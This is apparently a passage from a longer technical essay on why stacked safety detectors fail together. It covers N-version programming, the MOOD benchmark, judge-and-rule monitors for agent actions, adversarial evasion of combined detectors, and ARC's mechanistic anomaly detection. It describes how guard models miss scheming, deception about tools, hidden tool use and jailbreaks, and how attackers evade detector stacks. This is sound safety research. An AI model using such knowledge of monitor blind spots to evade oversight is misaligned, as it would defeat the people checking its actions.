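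The engineers could instead keep the total false-alarm rate at 1% by raising every threshold. With the bell-curve scores from the introduction, a single detector with a 1% false-alarm rate misses 63% of unfamiliar inputs. Ten detectors with independent false alarms could each flag only about 0.1% of ordinary inputs, so each would miss 86% of unfamiliar ones. If their misses were also independent, together they would miss only 23%. But if they all missed the same inputs, together they would still miss 86%, which is much worse than using one detector.

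The engineers can measure the stack's false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs, but the rate may differ on other harmless inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a language model. Four of the safeguards had thresholds that flagged 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. In a test of needless refusals, the estimated refusal rate based on the safeguards' individual results was 60%, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Such estimates can fail because some safeguards alter the prompt that later ones receive.

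### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the assumption of independent failures decades before anyone stacked safeguards around language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. This is supposed to work because programs written separately should fail independently.

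In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

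If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Three or more should have failed together less than once in the million tests, but did so 704 times. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all 323 of those tests. The Irvine program failed on fewer than 0.1% of all tests, but it would have been useless as a check on the Virginia program.

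About half of the faults affected two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, so the remaining faults are disproportionately shared. Detectors might have the same problem, since engineers fix the failures their tests reveal and may overlook the same things when they design the next detector.

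The experiment involved one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that they are useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence. But when the researchers combined the programs in threes by majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. These figures don't transfer directly to a stack of detectors, which fails only when every detector fails, whereas a vote fails when two of the three programs do. Still, the repeat experiment shows that redundancy can remove most failures even when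 they are correlated.

Correlation between detectors is a more serious obstacle for anyone who needs a guarantee. Six independent detectors that each miss 10% of harmful inputs would jointly miss one in a million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test about three million harmful inputs and find no joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems, and that other arguments for the assumption are too weak to make it an axiom.

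### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, called MOOD for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution", tests whether OOD detectors catch what a guard model misses. A guard model is a classifier trained to label a language model's conversations safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have learned from so many known failures that it is difficult to find one they have not seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations, from which they left out seven kinds of failure:

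- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request
- deception about tools, such as claiming that a failed tool call succeeded
- hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing a user's data
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant plans to cause harm and avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy
- controlling behaviour, in which the assistant steers users towards harming themselves

Feng and colleagues built the guards from language models whose pretraining data probably included text similar to the left-out failures. But they argue that guard models learn which behaviour is unsafe mainly from later training. They also used another language model to check that the left-out failures were rare in the training data.

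The OOD detectors were the perplexity and Mahalanobis scores. To combine them with the guard model, Feng and colleagues added the scores:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without using any of the seven left-out kinds. The threshold for the total flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. They also tested an ensemble of five guard models that used the highest of the five scores. The table gives recall for monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters:

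| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard and Mahalanobis | Guard, Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
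| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 80.4% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both OOD detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% across familiar and unfamiliar kinds, and from 31.3% to 39.2% across the seven unfamiliar kinds alone. The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model. Feng and colleagues found that its members' outputs were highly correlated, so the four extra members added little new information.

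The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with insecure code. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis score lowered recall on the three hardest kinds of conversation, for example from 8.5% to 2.2% on hidden tool use. Only a few tokens in these conversations are unusual, so the average perplexity stays low and dilutes the combined score. In a stack where each detector had its own fixed threshold, adding perplexity could not have lowered recall, but it would have raised the false-alarm rate.

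If a detector with recall $r$ missed cases independently of the guard model, adding it would multiply the guard model's miss rate by $1-r$. Across the seven unfamiliar kinds, the miss rate fell from 68.7% to 60.8%, equivalent to adding an independent detector with a recall of about 12%. For jailbreaks, the equivalent recall is 44%. The average improvement is small either because the OOD detectors caught few of these failures or because they mostly caught the same ones as the guard model. The comparison is rough because the detectors shared a threshold, so a conversation could be flagged for two moderately high scores when neither would have been enough alone.

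Another of their experiments used separate thresholds. Feng and colleagues trained seven guard models, each on the original data plus one of the seven left-out kinds. They then counted how many failures of each kind were flagged by at least one of the six models that had not trained on it. If we multiply the six miss rates together, we can compare this result with what independence would predict:

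| Unsafe conversations | Best of the six models | At least one of the six | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 59.9% | 68.6% | 98.7% |
| Scheming | 57.5% | 58.4% | 95.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 56.1% | 58.8% | 98.5% |
| Controlling behaviour | 87.0% | 90.7% | over 99.9% |

Together, the six models missed 31% of jailbreaks, whereas six independent models would have missed about 1%. Against scheming, the other five models added less than one percentage point to the best model's detection rate. Each model had a 1% false-alarm rate, so the six together might have flagged nearly 6% of familiar safe conversations. The models started from the same language model and shared most of their training data, which makes them a good example of the detectors "of the same kind" in the regress argument.

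Training a single model on the additional data sometimes worked better. A guard model trained on all six other kinds caught 81.6% of scheming conversations, compared with 58.4% for the six separate models. But it caught fewer jailbreaks, 61.2% compared with 68.6%.

The advantage of adding OOD detectors also depends on the alternatives. Allowing the guard model alone to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations raised its average recall to 44.1%, which is most of the improvement that the two OOD detectors gave at 1%. But adding the Mahalanobis detector at the 2% setting raised recall further, to 56.3%. With another family of language models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors slightly outperformed a guard with 32 billion parameters alone, with an average recall of 36.7% compared with 36.0%.

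The 1% false-alarm rate applied only to familiar conversations. Of the harmless Swahili conversations, the guard model alone flagged none, the guard model with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. Twenty Swahili examples reduced the Mahalanobis detector's rate to 7.6%, but a stack with several OOD detectors may need many such repairs.

### Judges and rules

Two detectors that work in different ways may overlap less. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Four were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 handwritten rules that searched each action's text for suspicious patterns. Yang tested them on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

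Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, they would have missed 1.1% in common, but they missed 5.2% in common. The rules were less accurate than either judge, missing 13.4%, but they and one of the judges missed only 1.3% in common, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The rules were therefore a better addition to that judge than the other judge was, because they missed only 12% of the actions that judge missed, while the other judge missed about half of them.

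To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent detectors would give the same protection:

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. If two detectors each miss 10% and jointly miss 1%, $n$ is 2. If they jointly miss 6%, it is about 1.2. Pairs of judges in the experiment were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 independent detectors, and pairs of a judge and the rules were worth between 1.8 and 2.1. By the same measure, Feng and colleagues' six guard models were worth about 1.6 independent detectors against jailbreaks.

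Improving a detector's own performance does not necessarily improve the stack. Yang added rules for actions involving cloud services, which reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

These results are encouraging for mixed stacks but have important limits. The rules missed 53% of what they should have blocked on a separate set of actions, involving cloud services and similar tasks, that they were not originally written to cover. Unfamiliar inputs were therefore a problem for handwritten rules too. Yang also cautions that the experiment did not establish independence. Only 7 of the 560 actions got past both the rules and the judge in the example, and with so few joint misses, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. The actions were also not designed to evade the safeguards.

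It is also unclear why the judges missed the same actions. Yang estimates that the difficulty of the actions accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the measure of difficulty. The rest might come from something the judges have in common, or from difficulty that the measure did not capture. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem with their seven safeguards. Much of the association between the safeguards disappeared once the analysis allowed for how easily the unprotected model produced each harmful answer.

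### Combined defences under attack

An attacker can search for inputs that every detector misses. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one against an attacker with full knowledge of them. They measured the average Euclidean distance between the original images and the attacker's altered versions.

They first tested feature squeezing, which simplifies an image in two ways meant to complement each other, then compares the classifier's outputs. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, the attacker needed an average change of 3.86 to fool the classifier after colour reduction, and 4.76 to evade the combined detector. On photographs, the attacker needed a change of 0.95 for colour reduction but only 0.60 for the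 combined detector. These comparisons are not exact, because the attacker of the combined detector also had to keep the outputs similar. But in both cases the attacker succeeded on every image.

He and colleagues then combined three detectors not designed to work together, and flagged an image if any of them did. One was a separate network that examined the image, another was a network that took the classifier's inner layers as input, and the third estimated how densely training examples surrounded the image in the classifier's final features. On photographs, the attacker needed an average change of 0.11 without any detector and 0.18 with all three, an increase of about 60%, but people still could not see the changes.

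The researchers also made images that fooled one detector and tested them on the others:

| Images made to fool | Fooled the separate network | Fooled the inner-layer network | Fooled the density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| The inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| The density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

These percentages are conditional miss rates, like the later factors in the calculation for a chain of detectors. The density detector would add little to either network, because it missed at least 92% of the images that fooled that network. Either network would add much more to the density detector, because each caught about four-fifths of the images that fooled the density detector. But this protection depended on the attacker ignoring the second detector. An attacker who took all three into account could evade them together with changes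 only slightly larger than those needed to evade the strongest one.

He et al. conclude that combining weak defences does not significantly improve robustness. This seems right for the defences they combined, but it does not show that combinations never help. Fort's ensembles of two networks were somewhat harder to fool than either network alone. However, the attacker in Sehwag et al. often evaded detectors that might have served as a second line of defence.

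### Choosing a second detector

Training a second detector on different data can help, but only if the new data help it recognize inputs the first one misses. Feng and colleagues trained six guard models with different additional data, yet the models missed many of the same failures. Engineers who already have recordings from another factory could use them to train a second detector or add them to the first one's training set. They would need to test both options, since neither was consistently better in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

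Using a model from another company may not make much difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies and have no known connection. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate models overall. Yang likewise found no clear advantage in combining judges from different companies.

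Adding a detector that uses a different signal looks more promising. Yang's rules searched for patterns in the text, while the judges assessed what an action would do. In the factory, a microphone could similarly complement a camera. However, two detectors can use the same information and still complement each other. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector improved on the guard model while using the guard model's own features, because it measured how unusual those features were rather than whether they indicated harm. Its average recall was 44.8% with those features and 39.4% with the original language model's features.

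A second detector with independent errors is useful only if it also has some ability to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones. A detector that flagged inputs at random would make errors independently of every other detector, but it would stop the same proportion of harmless inputs as harmful ones.

Engineers should therefore test a proposed detector on the harmful inputs the existing detectors miss and the ordinary inputs they accept. This would measure how many more errors the new detector would prevent and how many more unnecessary stops it would cause. To imitate an unforeseen machine, engineers could remove one known kind of unusual machine at a time from every detector's training data and repeat the test. This would be much more informative than comparing the detectors' separate miss rates, but it would still measure which failures the detectors share only for machines engineers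 already know about.

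## Ways to end the chain without another detector of the same kind

Every detector in the stack has to generalise from data that engineers collected before the unforeseen machine arrived. To end the regress, they need a method that does not depend on that generalisation. They could let the system study the inputs it receives in use, have the robot ask a person, add a safeguard simple enough to verify, or look for unusual causes of the robot's behaviour instead of unusual inputs. Some of these proposals come with theorems, but checking whether the theorems' assumptions hold may require another detector.

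### Learning from unlabelled inputs

The impossibility theorems for OOD detection apply to algorithms that see only ordinary inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the algorithm also see a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs before it decides which of them to answer. The result is a selective classifier, which applies a labelling rule $h$ to inputs in a set $S$ and abstains on all others.

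Suppose that objects are dangerous for the robot to reach towards if their heights fall within a single interval, but nobody knows where that interval is. The training set contains 1,000 objects, all harmless. Their heights divide the range into 1,001 gaps, counting the two ends, and the dangerous interval must lie inside one of them. The training data do not show which one, and flagging every gap would stop the robot for almost every new object.

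Suppose a batch of 1,000 new objects arrives, and 60 of them are between 1.402 and 1.405 metres tall, where the training set has none. Each is within 2 millimetres of a familiar height, so none looks unusual on its own, but 60 in one gap is suspicious. If the robot abstains on all objects in any gap that contains more than 10 new ones, and treats the rest as harmless, it will reach towards at most 10 dangerous objects in the batch, wherever the interval lies. When nothing has changed, a batch rarely has so many objects in one gap, so the robot would abstain on only about 6 objects in 1,000 on average.

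If the training set includes dangerous objects, the robot can avoid errors altogether. Suppose the known dangerous objects are between 1.4 and 1.6 metres tall, and the nearest harmless ones are 1.3 and 1.8 metres tall. The robot abstains only on heights from 1.3 to 1.4 and from 1.6 to 1.8 metres, which could be either dangerous or harmless. It can treat a 5-metre object as harmless, even if it has never seen one that tall, because any interval containing both that object and the known dangerous ones would also contain the harmless one at 1.8 metres. The selective classifier therefore abstains when the data don't determine the answer, which is closer to catching errors than to detecting unfamiliarity.

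Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled training inputs.
2. Search the possible labelling rules for one that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on as many new inputs as possible.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, then repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Stop when no such rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch.

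This works because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If $h$ still mislabelled more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the same distribution.

With $n$ training inputs, $n$ new inputs and labelling rules of VC dimension $d$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two quantities are both at most

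$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. One is the share of the batch that the classifier answers wrongly, and the other is the share of ordinary inputs on which it abstains. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. For $\delta = 1\%$, the bound is 22% with 1,000 inputs and 0.9% with a million. The argument about gaps gave much better figures for 1,000 inputs, but it works only for intervals.

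The bound on errors holds for any batch, even one from an attacker who knows the training data, $h$ and the algorithm. An attacker who finds one input that $h$ mislabels could submit it a thousand times. A selective classifier that fixed $S$ in advance might answer wrongly every time, but Rejectron can respond to the repetition.

The classifier's abstention rate on unfamiliar inputs has no comparable limit. Its abstention rate in deployment can exceed its rate on ordinary inputs by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If the distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the classifier may abstain on everything in deployment.

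The guarantee also assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. If the dangerous heights could form five separate intervals, the robot might reach towards 50 dangerous objects instead of 10. If they could form any pattern, there would be no useful limit on that number. The engineers therefore still have to know something about what makes a new machine dangerous, although they no longer need to know what it will look like.

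The labelling rule must also stay the same after training. Suppose the factory electrifies a metal rail that used to be harmless, without changing its appearance. The robot's inputs look the same as before, so neither studying unlabelled inputs nor adding another detector with the same inputs can reveal that the correct action has changed.

Finally, the robot usually has to act before a whole batch has arrived. The engineers could run the algorithm on each day's recordings and use the result the next day, but this would not prevent an accident on the new machine's first day.

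### Rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the best rule in a class, which can take too long even for fairly simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain faster algorithms by allowing the learner to reject a whole test set. The algorithm receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either returns a classifier or refuses to. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

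- If it returns a classifier, the classifier's error rate in deployment is at most $\epsilon$.
- If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it returns a classifier.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of powers and products of the input's features. Suppose a sensor reading $x$ follows the standard bell curve in training, so that $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ have averages of 1, 0 and 3. Take the two polynomials $x$ and $x^2$. Their squared difference is

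$$(x-x^2)^2 = x^2-2x^3+x^4,$$

which has an average of $1-0+3=4$. Any deployment distribution with the same three moments gives the same average, however different it is in other ways. If two low-degree polynomials nearly agree on the training inputs and enough moments match, they must therefore nearly agree on the deployment inputs too. When such polynomials closely approximate the correct rule from above and below, a polynomial that fits the training data stays accurate in deployment.

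This test avoids part of the regress because its reliability comes from a proof rather than from examples of earlier shifts. It also checks only the moments that matter for the rules under consideration, so it does not have to detect every shift, which could require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

However, the algorithm is only required to accept when there is no shift at all. If the factory dims its lamps at night, the algorithm may reject the images from every night even though the robot still works perfectly well. The efficient versions apply to simple rules, such as small decision trees, and assume that the training inputs follow a Gaussian or uniform distribution, which camera images do not. For some other classes of rules, such as convex regions, Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting both conditions takes much longer than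 ordinary learning.

They also consider cases where the correct rule changes. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest sum of training and deployment error rates that any single rule in the class achieves. If the rule with the smallest sum is wrong on 1% of training inputs and 9% of deployment inputs, $\lambda$ is 10%. The guaranteed error rate is a constant multiple of $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable.

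This extension does not solve the problem of the electrified rail. Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct labels for deployment inputs, which the engineers do not have, so an accepted batch could still have a large $\lambda$.

### Asking a mentor

A human supervisor can supply some of the missing labels, but the agent has to know when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives a sequence of inputs. For each input, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these probabilities, which can be low even when their average is high. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

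The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, with the agent asking on a shrinking share of steps. To make this possible, they assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe on input $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action. Then for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

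$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Under local generalization, applying the mentor's advice for one situation to another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L = 0.5$ and the situations are 0.01 apart, the chance changes by at most 0.005.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. With $L = 1$, the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action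 carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has roughly a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm that asks on a vanishing share of steps.

However, the regret and the share of steps with questions can both approach zero if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known class of limited complexity. One version of the theorem requires the class to have a finite VC dimension and the inputs not to concentrate too heavily in small regions. The other allows any sequence of inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

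The algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules for the mentor's behaviour. On a small, random share of steps, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of rules that disagree with the answer. On other steps, it picks a rule according to the weights. It takes the action the rule proposes if the mentor has chosen that action on a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

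The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Both limits are needed to keep the total risk low. For example, a thousand mistakes, each with at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, add at most 0.1% to the chance of one.

The share of steps with questions can shrink extremely slowly. If each input has $n$ features, the upper bound contains the factor $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table leaves out the bound's other factors:

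| Number of features | Factor after a million steps | Factor after a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These are upper bounds, so the real share may be smaller, but the theorem guarantees little practical independence for a robot whose input has thousands of pixels.

The regress can return through the measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues point out that the distance to the nearest earlier question could be an OOD detector's score. They note that their assumption only requires a suitable representation of the inputs to exist, but the agent still has to measure distances in one. If the robot's features do not encode the blade, two scenes that differ only in the blade are at distance zero. The mentor's advice for one can be disastrous in the other, so local generalization fails for every value of $L$. The robot then treats the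 scene as familiar and does not ask for help. The time rule in CoinRun avoided measuring similarity, but only by reacting late.

The mentor must also be safe almost always. Plaut and colleagues think people should ensure this in high-stakes applications, and that it may be better to avoid applications where they can't. In the factory, a supervisor who has never seen the new machine might give bad advice. But unlike another detector, the supervisor can read the manual, call the manufacturer or switch the machine off before deciding.

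### A component simple enough to verify

A safeguard does not have to use machine learning. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

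Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this difference to avoid the problem of correlated failures. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. They pessimistically assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Then

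$$P(\text{system fails})\le p_A\times p_B.$$

We can multiply these probabilities because imperfection is a permanent property of the simple channel. If $p_A$ is known, learning that the simple channel has a fault does not change the probability that the complex channel fails on a particular demand. We could not multiply the miss rates of two ordinary detectors in this way.

The two channels may still have a problem in common, such as a faulty sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby represent doubts about this by a probability $C$, and pessimistically assume that the system always fails if there is such a problem. The bound becomes approximately

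$$C+P_A\times P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' own estimates. They suggest $10^{-5}$ as a plausible value for $C$, in line with a limit that UK nuclear assessors use. The other values in this table are illustrative:

| $P_A$ | $P_B$ | $C$ | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $10^{-5}$ | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $10^{-5}$ | 11 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1% | $10^{-5}$ | About 1 in 100 |
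| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 100 |

The third row is the most relevant to distributional shift. Estimating $P_A$ by testing requires test cases that arise with the same probabilities as real demands, so an estimate from the old factory may be worthless once new machines arrive. Even if the learned system then always fails, the bound is still about 1%, because a simple channel that has no faults works on every demand, including unfamiliar ones.

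But engineers cannot observe $P_B$ as a failure rate over time. If 100 teams build the simple channel by the same methods and one of them introduces a fault, $P_B$ is 1%. Ninety-nine factories are then fully protected, apart from the risks in $C$, and the other may have no useful second channel. Assessors can lower their estimate of $P_B$ through mechanical proofs and extensive tests, but any test failure disproves the claim that the channel is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

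The switch that cuts the robot's power when its arm crosses a line on the floor is a natural candidate for the simple channel. Engineers could verify the switch and its wiring, and no visual disguise would stop it from working. This ends the regress for one danger, the arm crossing the line.

The regress returns when we ask whether the line is in the right place. A proof can show that the switch enforces a requirement, but not that the requirement covers every way the robot might cause harm. For example, a blade beside the parts tray may be on the permitted side. If the engineers think there is a 1% chance of a serious omission, $C$ is 1% and dominates the bound, as the last row of the table shows. Engineers can defend a small value of $C$ more easily when they can state the critical requirements precisely, as they can for a reactor, than when the requirement is "do nothing dangerous around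 new machines".

Shared sensors can also make a verified component ineffective. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data in software that had no diverse backup. If the switch took the arm's position from the robot's own vision system instead of a separate sensor, it would depend on the learned model it was supposed to guard against.

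### Looking for unusual reasons

Few engineers could write a requirement that covers everything a capable AI system might do wrong. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have proposed instead comparing the reasons for a model's behaviour in deployment with those in training. A speaker on the podcast AXRP (2023) illustrated the worry with an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. The answer is always no in training, so the AI behaves well, but in deployment it may find an opportunity, even when the input looks normal to an ordinary detector.

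Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC, 2022) uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. On trusted training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, it might appear because a thief has tampered with the cameras. Christiano proposes finding an explanation for why the model predicts a visible diamond in training, then testing whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction. An input is therefore anomalous if the explanation fails to account for the model's prediction, however familiar or strange the input looks.

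An explanation will usually contain several mechanisms. Suppose the model's predictions of a visible diamond in training have these causes:

| Cause | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% |
| A guard stops a thief | 9.9% |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

The engineers do not know which causes are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 0.5% of cases. They consider every set of causes that explains at least 99.5% of the training cases, and flag a new case if any of these sets fails to explain it. Without tampering, the remaining causes still explain 99.9% of the training cases, so the method flags cases of tampering. Without the guard, they explain only 90.1%, so the method accepts cases where a guard stops a thief.

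If thefts had been much rarer in training and the guard accounted for only 0.1% of cases, the method would also flag the guard. ARC recognises that an AI that invents a new and effective way to protect the diamond may look as suspicious as one that deceives the cameras. One possible remedy is to add a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to tamper with each separately. Whether this works depends on how researchers define explanations.

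The choice of behaviour to explain also matters. If the factory robot has learned to reach for any part in a tray, it reaches past a blade for the same reason that it reached for parts in training. Engineers who explained only the reaching might therefore find nothing unusual. They would have to explain why reaching caused no harm in training, which was partly because the simulator had no blades near the trays.

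In an online discussion of ARC's proposal, a sceptic said that automated anomaly detection seemed to involve a second AI, which would itself need aligning. A defender replied that it was not supposed to involve one. The detector would search for an explanation of the training behaviour, then for a part of that explanation that covers nearly all of the behaviour but not the new case. Both searches are problems in NP, so a simple procedure could check any proposed solution, however it was found. The defender agreed that training a second AI to detect whether something is weird would not sound like progress, and that using the same AI techniques for the search would create further alignment problems.

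This reply points to a real difference from an ordinary detector, but it does not fully escape the regress. If the search finds a good partial explanation that fails on the new input, a checker can confirm that the input should be flagged. If the search finds nothing, there may be no such explanation, or the search may have been too weak. A simple checker cannot tell which is true, so the system could wrongly accept the input. The checker also needs a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have in 2022. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible, though he was optimistic about the approach overall.

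Experiments have so far used cruder substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob-like prompts among harder questions with new names. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the detectors, with the best in brackets:

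| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Multiplication | 0.886 (1.000) | 0.921 (1.000) |
| City populations | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Llama had never learned the faulty rule on some tasks, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, but the populations result is harder to interpret because almost all the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones.

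Different detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis score's results correlated at 0.97 with those of another outlier score that used the same activations. They correlated at only 0.60 with those of a detector that estimated how changes inside the model would affect its answer, but simply combining the two types of detector did not improve performance.

These detectors learned what normal activity looks like and flagged departures from it, so the regress applies to them in its original form. Johnston and colleagues did not test the kind of explanation ARC wants, so their mixed results do not refute ARC's proposal.

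ARC has since put mechanistic anomaly detection "mostly on the back burner", according to a more recent overview by an ARC researcher who does not speak for the whole organisation. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher cannot say how it would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC is now mainly trying to estimate a model's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It hopes eventually to estimate the probability of rare catastrophic behaviour and train models to reduce it.

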